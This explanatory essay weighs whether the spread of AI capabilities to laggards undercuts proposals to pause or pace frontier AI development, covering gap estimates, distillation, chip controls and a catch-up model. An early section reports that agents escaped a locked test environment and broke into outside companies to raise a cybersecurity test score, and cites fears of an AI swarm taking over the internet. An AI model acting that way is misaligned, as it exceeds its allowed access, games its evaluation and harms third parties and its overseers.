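# Does the spread of AI capabilities undermine the case for pausing frontier development?

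## The objection and the pauses it is aimed at

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary halt to building AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. Under most versions of the idea, people would keep using the models they already have. The frontier means the best models at a given moment and, by extension, the few companies that train them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Pacing is a broader term for a company or government deliberately keeping development slower than it could be, and a pause is the extreme case. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026) that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers talk of pacing to talk of a pause.

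Laggards are all the developers behind the frontier, including Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot, smaller Western developers, and developers of open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and adapt. Diffusion is the spread of capabilities from the frontier to laggards. It happens through published research, staff who change jobs, theft, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

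Opponents of a pause most often argue from the spread of AI capabilities. If the leading developers stop, they say, those behind them will keep going, close the gap and perhaps take the lead. Once the leaders start again, everyone will advance suddenly by using the chips and ideas that accumulated during the pause. On this view, careful developers would lose their position and safety would improve very little.

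### Why anyone wants to slow down

The case for a pause starts from the premise that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the work of making them safe. That work includes training a model to do what its makers intend (alignment), looking inside it to learn how it arrives at its outputs (interpretability), testing it for dangerous abilities, and building safeguards against misuse. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which takes part in this process. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that developers may also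 have to pace AI so that society can "harden" around each new level of capability.

Both men had in mind a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He offers no calculation for this, but the break-in is well documented. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years are needed. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. The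 disagreement matters because a lead long enough to cover a one-year slowdown may be far too short for a five-year one.

### What the main proposals asked for

The idea of a pause first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The leading laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could have learned little from them about the risks of stronger ones.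 He asks of any pause what people would do with the extra time, and he believes that by 2026 there was a good answer.

More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter did not call for a slowdown yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the tools were for use if one "ever becomes necessary". OpenAI endorsed the goal as a company, in a statement that places the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

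Amodei went further in September 2026 with a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for this understanding, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

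A full pause does appear in Amodei's plan, but only as its most drastic step. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists, as the 2023 letter did not, that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wants tighter limits on chip exports, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. Two months later, his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The most prominent advocate of pacing therefore accepts much of the argument against a pause, though he still wants to slow down.

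Lifland replied on 1 December that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

### Three forms of pause, and a delay that is none of them

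These proposals combine several kinds of pause, which diffusion affects differently. In a unilateral pause, one country's developers stop without needing any other country's consent, while other countries remain free to continue. The AI Futures Project has worked out domestic options of this kind for the United States, and Lifland's proposed first step is one of them.

A ceiling at the current frontier forbids only the training of models more capable than today's best, so developers that are behind may still catch up. The signers of the 2023 letter wanted this kind of ceiling, set at GPT-4.

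An international pause binds at least the United States and China and gives each some way to check on the other, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The characteristic danger of such a pause is breakout, in which a party to the agreement resumes the forbidden work, secretly or openly. Forms of pause can overlap, because some are defined by who stops and others by what they stop doing. The 2023 letter, for example, proposed a ceiling for every laboratory worldwide.

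Delaying the release of a finished model is different from not training it. In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had delayed the release of its latest model after its own researchers raised safety concerns. A day later Altman described a larger sacrifice, saying that pacing at OpenAI "includes sometimes not training a model", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A company that delays a release loses revenue but keeps its technical position, because its staff can still use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. The frontier then advances out of public view.

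Amodei proposes a waiting period to address this gap. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. Lifland estimates that if such a rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. He estimates that delaying a single pretraining run (the long first phase of training) by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the second figure, and both estimates are very uncertain. Even so, the two measures differ in effect by a factor of roughly twenty, though a company could describe either as "slowing down".

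### The objection in 2026

President Donald Trump put the objection most bluntly. On 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote on Truth Social that only China was happy about opposition to AI and data centres, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Republic World, *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). On 29 September, while the heads of the leading AI companies were in Washington for lunch with him, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He was also cool towards joint restraint. The Korea Times quotes him as saying of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

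Trump's position had not changed by November. He told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports. Days earlier, his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several countries, a way to hold China back without slowing the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", The New Indian Express reports.

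Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". He sees two ways to win the race, reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and he believes that Amodei's plan endangers both. He says China already leads on open weights, citing three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model Qwen. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objects to the July letter because no one could verify a pact with China. It argues that outsiders can observe greenhouse gases by satellite but cannot observe progress on an AI model, so a pact would slow "exactly one country: ours". As a precedent, it cites the Paris climate agreement, under which, it says, the United States cut emissions at once while China let its own rise until about 2030.

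Some complaints raised alongside the objection are not about diffusion. The Dossier author asks how a slowdown would affect a man with advanced cancer, and the ChinaTalk panel, discussing a rebuttal by the investor David Sacks, considered what an eighteen-month pause would mean for cancer cures. Delayed benefits would be a drawback of pausing even if there were no laggards.

### Four claims inside one objection

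Put together, the argument from diffusion contains four claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

1. Laggards will continue. When the leaders stop, other companies and other countries go on training stronger models.
2. The laggards' speed does not depend on the leader. They advance as fast behind a stationary frontier as behind a moving one.
3. A laggard in front is worse than the present leader in front.
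4. Progress that developers hold back comes out later all at once. Chips and better methods accumulate during the pause, and this stock, known as an overhang, allows unusually fast progress when it ends.

Whether laggards continue depends on what they want and fear. Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. Between states the incentives may differ. The New Indian Express summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. For some values both players pause, and for others both race. In a third case both would like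 to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In a fourth, which the preprint labels Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. Trump, Leavy and the Dossier author expect Subversion. In the model, that outcome disappears when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" amounts to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement.

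Whether the laggards would keep going is a separate question from how fast they would go, and people who press the objection often take their speed for granted. A Chinese laboratory might be determined to continue during an American pause and still slow down, if much of its progress comes from distilling American models and reading American research. A country could also have everything it needs to proceed alone and choose to wait.

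Whether it would be worse for a laggard to take the lead depends on who the laggard is and on what one fears. Trump and Amodei both have China in mind. If OpenAI paused and Google DeepMind passed it, authoritarian government would not be a reason to think the result worse. An open-weight developer would raise another worry, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. People who mainly fear misuse will care a good deal about who leads, while those who mainly fear that any developer would lose control of a sufficiently powerful system will care more about how much safety work the leader has done.

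The claim about stored progress does not depend on laggards. Even if every developer stopped on the same day and nobody cheated, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods, so the restart might still be abrupt. This claim therefore applies to an international pause even when the pause makes the first claim false. All four claims apply to a unilateral pause. How far they apply to a ceiling at the current frontier depends largely on how many laggards the rule binds and how much research continues below the ceiling.

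## How far behind the laggards are and how they keep up

How much the leaders would lose by pausing depends partly on how far ahead they are. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are about as far behind. How the laggards stay so close matters just as much, because their progress may depend on the leaders continuing to advance.

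People use "gap" to mean two things. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader reached the laggard's present level. Catch-up time is how many months the laggard would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today. Nearly all published figures are raw leads, because anyone can calculate a raw lead from past results, whereas a catch-up time is a forecast.

### What the measurements show

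Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a smallest gap of four months and a largest of 14. Epoch reads these lags off its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The index borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, each model has a capability C, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

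expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to models' actual scores. Models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, and an easy test that every strong model passes does little to distinguish them.

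Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes that estimate to Epoch and reports a separate Mozilla calculation of 4.4 months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It fitted one curve to open models and another to closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. Open models reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed models did. Task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so if both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

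The four-month lag also applies to models running in large data centres. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of the summer, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it uses 64 or more AI chips. A company or a government can run such a model, but an individual with one machine is more than four months behind.

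The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 from Zhipu and V4-Pro from DeepSeek performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

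Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, measures the gap in scores rather than time. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26% on chatbot benchmarks in January 2024 and by 1.7% little more than a year later, according to Xataka's *Estados Unidos ha perdido casi toda su ventaja en IA*. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* gives the Stanford figures for individual tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and language understanding, the American lead fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 points in 2024. On MMMU, which tests general reasoning, it fell less, from 13.5 points to 8.1.

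### Why the numbers disagree

Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising at the time. When the leaders have nearly mastered a test, scores bunch together near the top, and a difference of 0.3 points may hide a large difference in ability. On a test that models are still learning to pass, a large gap may amount to a few weeks of progress. The best score on SWE-Bench, a coding test, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, so a ten-point gap represented less than two months of progress at that rate. Which country leads can also depend on the test. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than any American model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, though no Chinese model has ever led Epoch's combined index.

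Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, shows how much the estimated lag depends on method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the model's distance from the American frontier in several ways.

| Yardstick | Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Nearest American models | about 1.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
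| Epoch Capabilities Index | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Projected date of matching Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

The Artificial Analysis index, from a company that ranks models, gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions on its own. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 does very well at that kind of work and less well elsewhere. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Comparing a model with its nearest neighbours gives a different result from comparing trend lines because companies release models in jumps. A trend line smooths over those jumps, but it will also smooth over a real break in the trend.

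The eleven months in the bottom row run from April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, to March 2027, when Chinese models are projected to match it. That is less than eight months after Kimi K3's release in July. The projection assumes that Chinese developers keep their recent pace, which a halt at the frontier might change.

Release dates also make the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their strongest models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs as soon as they can. A ChinaTalk analysis of what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones slowed therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month average, bringing the gap to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, but the adjustment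 is surely in the right direction. The internal date is the relevant one for judging a pause, because a company that stopped training tomorrow would still have its unreleased models.

Trend lines drawn in the summer on the Artificial Analysis index showed Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, but the gap appears to have widened since. On 1 September, by Mozilla's count, the best open model was three points behind the leader. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47. Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests between those dates, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but that change seems unlikely to explain all of the increase from three points to eighteen. Epoch separately estimated that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's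 Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the long-run average gap.

### Ideas and people

Followers first learn from the leader that something can be done. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories had their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites both as examples of spillover. Such knowledge spreads through papers, gossip and researchers who change employers.

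Spillovers can save competitors a good deal of money, because finding out what works costs far more than doing it once. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor who knew which experiments had succeeded could in principle skip most of them.

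Followers still run many experiments of their own. MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the smaller Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would move on meanwhile. Frontier companies also learn from others by reading the academic literature and studying open models, and they hire from poorer laboratories at salaries those laboratories cannot match. Epoch puts early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It doubts that copying ideas helps laboratories with little compute much more than it helps those with a lot, and a laboratory with ten times as many chips keeps that advantage when both sides use the same method.

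### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower use a stronger model's outputs to train its own. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to do this. The stronger model can write new training examples, supply step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, or remove errors and duplicates from a training set. It can also grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries to solve problems and whatever succeeded is strengthened. Grading simple sums doesn't require an expert, but judging whether a program still works after being fully translated into another programming language does.

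According to CNAS, the gains compound because a model that has imitated good solutions can solve more of its practice problems and so learns more from practising. Distillation also spares the follower the most expensive stage, because it can copy the results of the leader's trial and error in reinforcement learning without repeating the work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

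Some of this is ordinary practice. Companies distil their own large models into small ones, and OpenAI sells tools for customers to do the same. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents in which researchers openly explain how they used American models. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

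American companies object to the industrial-scale collection of their models' outputs in violation of their terms of use. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. The reported volume grew more than tenfold, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

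Nathan Lambert of Interconnects estimates the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch estimates were in the full set of worked examples used to fine-tune R1. The February volume was large, but it need not have had a large effect. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert examined what the three companies had asked Claude to do and judged the impact "very mixed".

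The best experimental evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek, which trained several smaller models on R1's output. In Epoch's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a Qwen model with about as many active parameters scored 72.6% after distillation. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, another mathematics test, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, and probably less than tenfold.

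These experiments could overstate how much distilling Claude or GPT helps, because DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, while American companies hide most of theirs. The experiments could also understate it, because they did not cover newer uses such as grading. Finding out would require training a large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

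Comparing the finished models does not show how much distillation helps either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests such as SWE-Bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce that pattern, because coding skill may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to use scarce compute on skills that customers pay for. CNAS argues from the firms' behaviour that companies in a cut-throat market would not go to such trouble to distil if it did not help them. That is a fair argument for some benefit, but it does not show how much.

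*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's politics, argues that the constant lag of a few months looks like a cycle in which Chinese developers distil a new American model and then release their own. Epoch instead explains the steady gap by the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which has not changed much. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect of distillation oversold. It accepts that output from frontier models gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting it off would slow that progress substantially.

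### Cheaper data, open weights and theft

Followers benefit partly from buying late. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest specialist datasets and for training environments, the simulated workplaces and problem sets in which models practise during reinforcement learning. Suppliers often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk imagines two identical laboratories, one of which waits, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else. Nobody has measured how many months this advantage is worth. CNAS notes that China's own industry for such data is underdeveloped, and takes this as a hint that Chinese laboratories use distillation instead.

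Open weights let one laggard's progress reach the others at once, since continuing to train a published model costs much less than starting again. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, attributes faster iteration among Chinese laboratories to their habit of open release. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has adopted a DeepSeek method for processing long texts at lower cost. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled a skill from an American model, others can distil it from that developer's model without using an American service. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so an American pause would not stop this sharing. But sharing can only bring the other laggards up to the level of the best one, which would need some other way to reach the frontier.

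Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have its capabilities at once, without paying to train it, if they had the chips to run it. American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, and CNAS regards distillation as a way round those defences, since it does not require the weights. Spies might also steal research secrets. ChinaTalk lists both kinds of theft among the ways China benefits from American work but does not estimate how much either contributes, and the published estimates of the gap do not try to separate their effects. A single successful theft could matter more than years of distillation, so the average lag may be a poor guide to this danger.

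### Chips from abroad

The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that focuses on global risks. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which one Dutch company, ASML, makes, and it cannot produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours expects that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will still come from American chips at the end of 2027.

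Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they acquired more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in others, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Stricter controls in transit countries seem to help. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

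Renting is the largest channel. Until recently, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could use them in data centres abroad, most often in Malaysia or Singapore. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. The US Commerce Department's new rule limiting remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

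Chinese models are competitive despite this shortage. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains that export controls constrain a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A company with few chips can still concentrate them on one good model. It will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers, but benchmark comparisons don't measure that shortfall.

### What following is worth

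The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has tried to estimate the benefit of distillation in months. ChinaTalk calls this the best work on the question so far and explains the reasoning. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. From the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's with R1, the institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half of the lead.

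The figures are consistent. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies 3.25 months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours expresses it. At that rate, whatever drives the frontier grows about thirteenfold a year. That is too fast for chips alone, so the conversion presumably counts better methods as well as more hardware.

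An error of a factor of two in the compute ratio changes the estimated lead by only about three months. If the ratio were ten, roughly the difference Epoch assumes between laboratories with little compute and those at the frontier, the implied lead would be eleven months. But it is unclear what the ratio of 16 compares. ChinaTalk applies it to the leading laboratories and 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries. The two ratios could differ, because a country's chips do not all go to its best laboratory.

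A harder problem is that the estimate leaves no room for other channels. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives 6.5, which is almost exactly the observed gap. Cheaper data, published ideas, theft and Chinese ingenuity would then have to contribute nothing, unless other American advantages, such as better-paid researchers, cancel them out. ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth more than 6.5 months once it counts these channels. Yet if the true gap is nine months, as its allowance for unreleased models suggests, a 13-month compute lead leaves only four months for all the channels together. The two adjustments conflict, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a similar conclusion to the institute in the Hindustan Times article, saying that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double. A benefit of three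 to seven months seems a reasonable reading, though the evidence is thin.

### How much the Chinese laboratories do themselves

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that distillation does "not fully explain" what Chinese laboratories have achieved. He pointed to their published inventions. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both developed versions of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the rest of a text, that need less computation, and Moonshot's can handle up to a million tokens at a time. Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each token. Alibaba has put much effort into quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware. American researchers recognise this work as original.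 Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations made a similar argument to Reuters. A US official disagreed, saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

Epoch accepts that these inventions are real but doubts that they close the gap. Scarcity may push a lab towards risky ideas that save compute, but testing ideas also takes compute. The labs with the most compute produced scaling laws (the rules that predict how performance improves with size), reasoning models and the modern language model. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind nearly all language models, bring larger gains to developers with more compute. When DeepSeek publishes a form of attention that needs less compute, American companies can use it too.

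Chan and Epoch disagree less than they appear to. Epoch's argument is about the gap between two competitors that are both advancing, and an invention that both adopt does not change that gap. If the leader paused, every invention that Chinese laboratories made on their own would narrow it. Chan's evidence is therefore more useful for estimating how fast China could advance during a pause than for explaining why it is seven months behind today.

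### The crackdown of 2026

During 2026 the American companies made distillation much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic has also started charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. It estimates that its measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

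These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic lobbies for the government action against distillation that Amodei has called for. Anthropic expects people to find ways round its own measures. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A mathematical answer may be of little use to a rival without the working behind it, but a customer who asks for software has to receive the software and can test whether it runs. Chinese laboratories seem to have gained most from American models in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

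The first signs of an effect came in November, when Zhipu did not release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, as planned. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the safeguards against distillation in part and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The missed release is public, but these explanations and forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and Chinese companies have their own reasons to complain about American restrictions.

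Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow from three to six months to about nine. On the Institute for Progress's figures, it should grow further, towards 13 months, if the safeguards hold, and China would fall another three months behind if it lost half its compute. The chip rule arrived only weeks after the tighter safeguards, so it will be hard to attribute a wider gap in 2027 to either one. If the gap stayed at seven months despite both, that would be strong evidence that Chinese laboratories depend on American models much less than the institute supposes.

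## How long a lead lasts when only the leader slows down

David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. He treats the lead as something a pause uses up month by month, so a country seven months ahead could pause for seven months at most.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, reply that today's gap matters less than how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. That depends on how much of Chinese models' ability is homegrown, from Chinese chips, talent and data, and how much comes from American sources through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the like.

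Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, says a developer is "burning a lead" if it slows down on its own and uses the time for safety work without falling behind. He contrasts this with "dropping out of the race", which means slowing or stopping even though others will pass, perhaps because the developer refuses to risk being the one that destroys humanity, whatever its rivals do. Nearly all the arguments for a unilateral American pause are arguments for burning a lead. Carlsmith notes that burning a lead gives a developer only as much time as the lead lasts. For this purpose, a lead's length depends on catch-up time rather than the raw lead.

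### A leader, a follower and the gap between them

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower. The follower's own research moves it forward at a speed a. It also learns from the leader, and this diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G every month, so its total speed is a + δG. Diffusion is proportional to the gap because the follower has less left to copy as it catches up.

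Suppose the leader halts. Nothing widens the gap any more, so it shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

The raw lead comes from the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, it was travelling at a + δG₀, and at that speed it would cover the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Gan writes u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in u alone:

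T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Take a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. The ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the start. If the gap begins at 100 points, it closes like this:

| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Points a month from own research | Points a month from diffusion |
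|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower would catch up in six months if it kept its initial speed of 16.7 points a month. But it keeps slowing because each month it has less left to learn from the leader, and it covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research.

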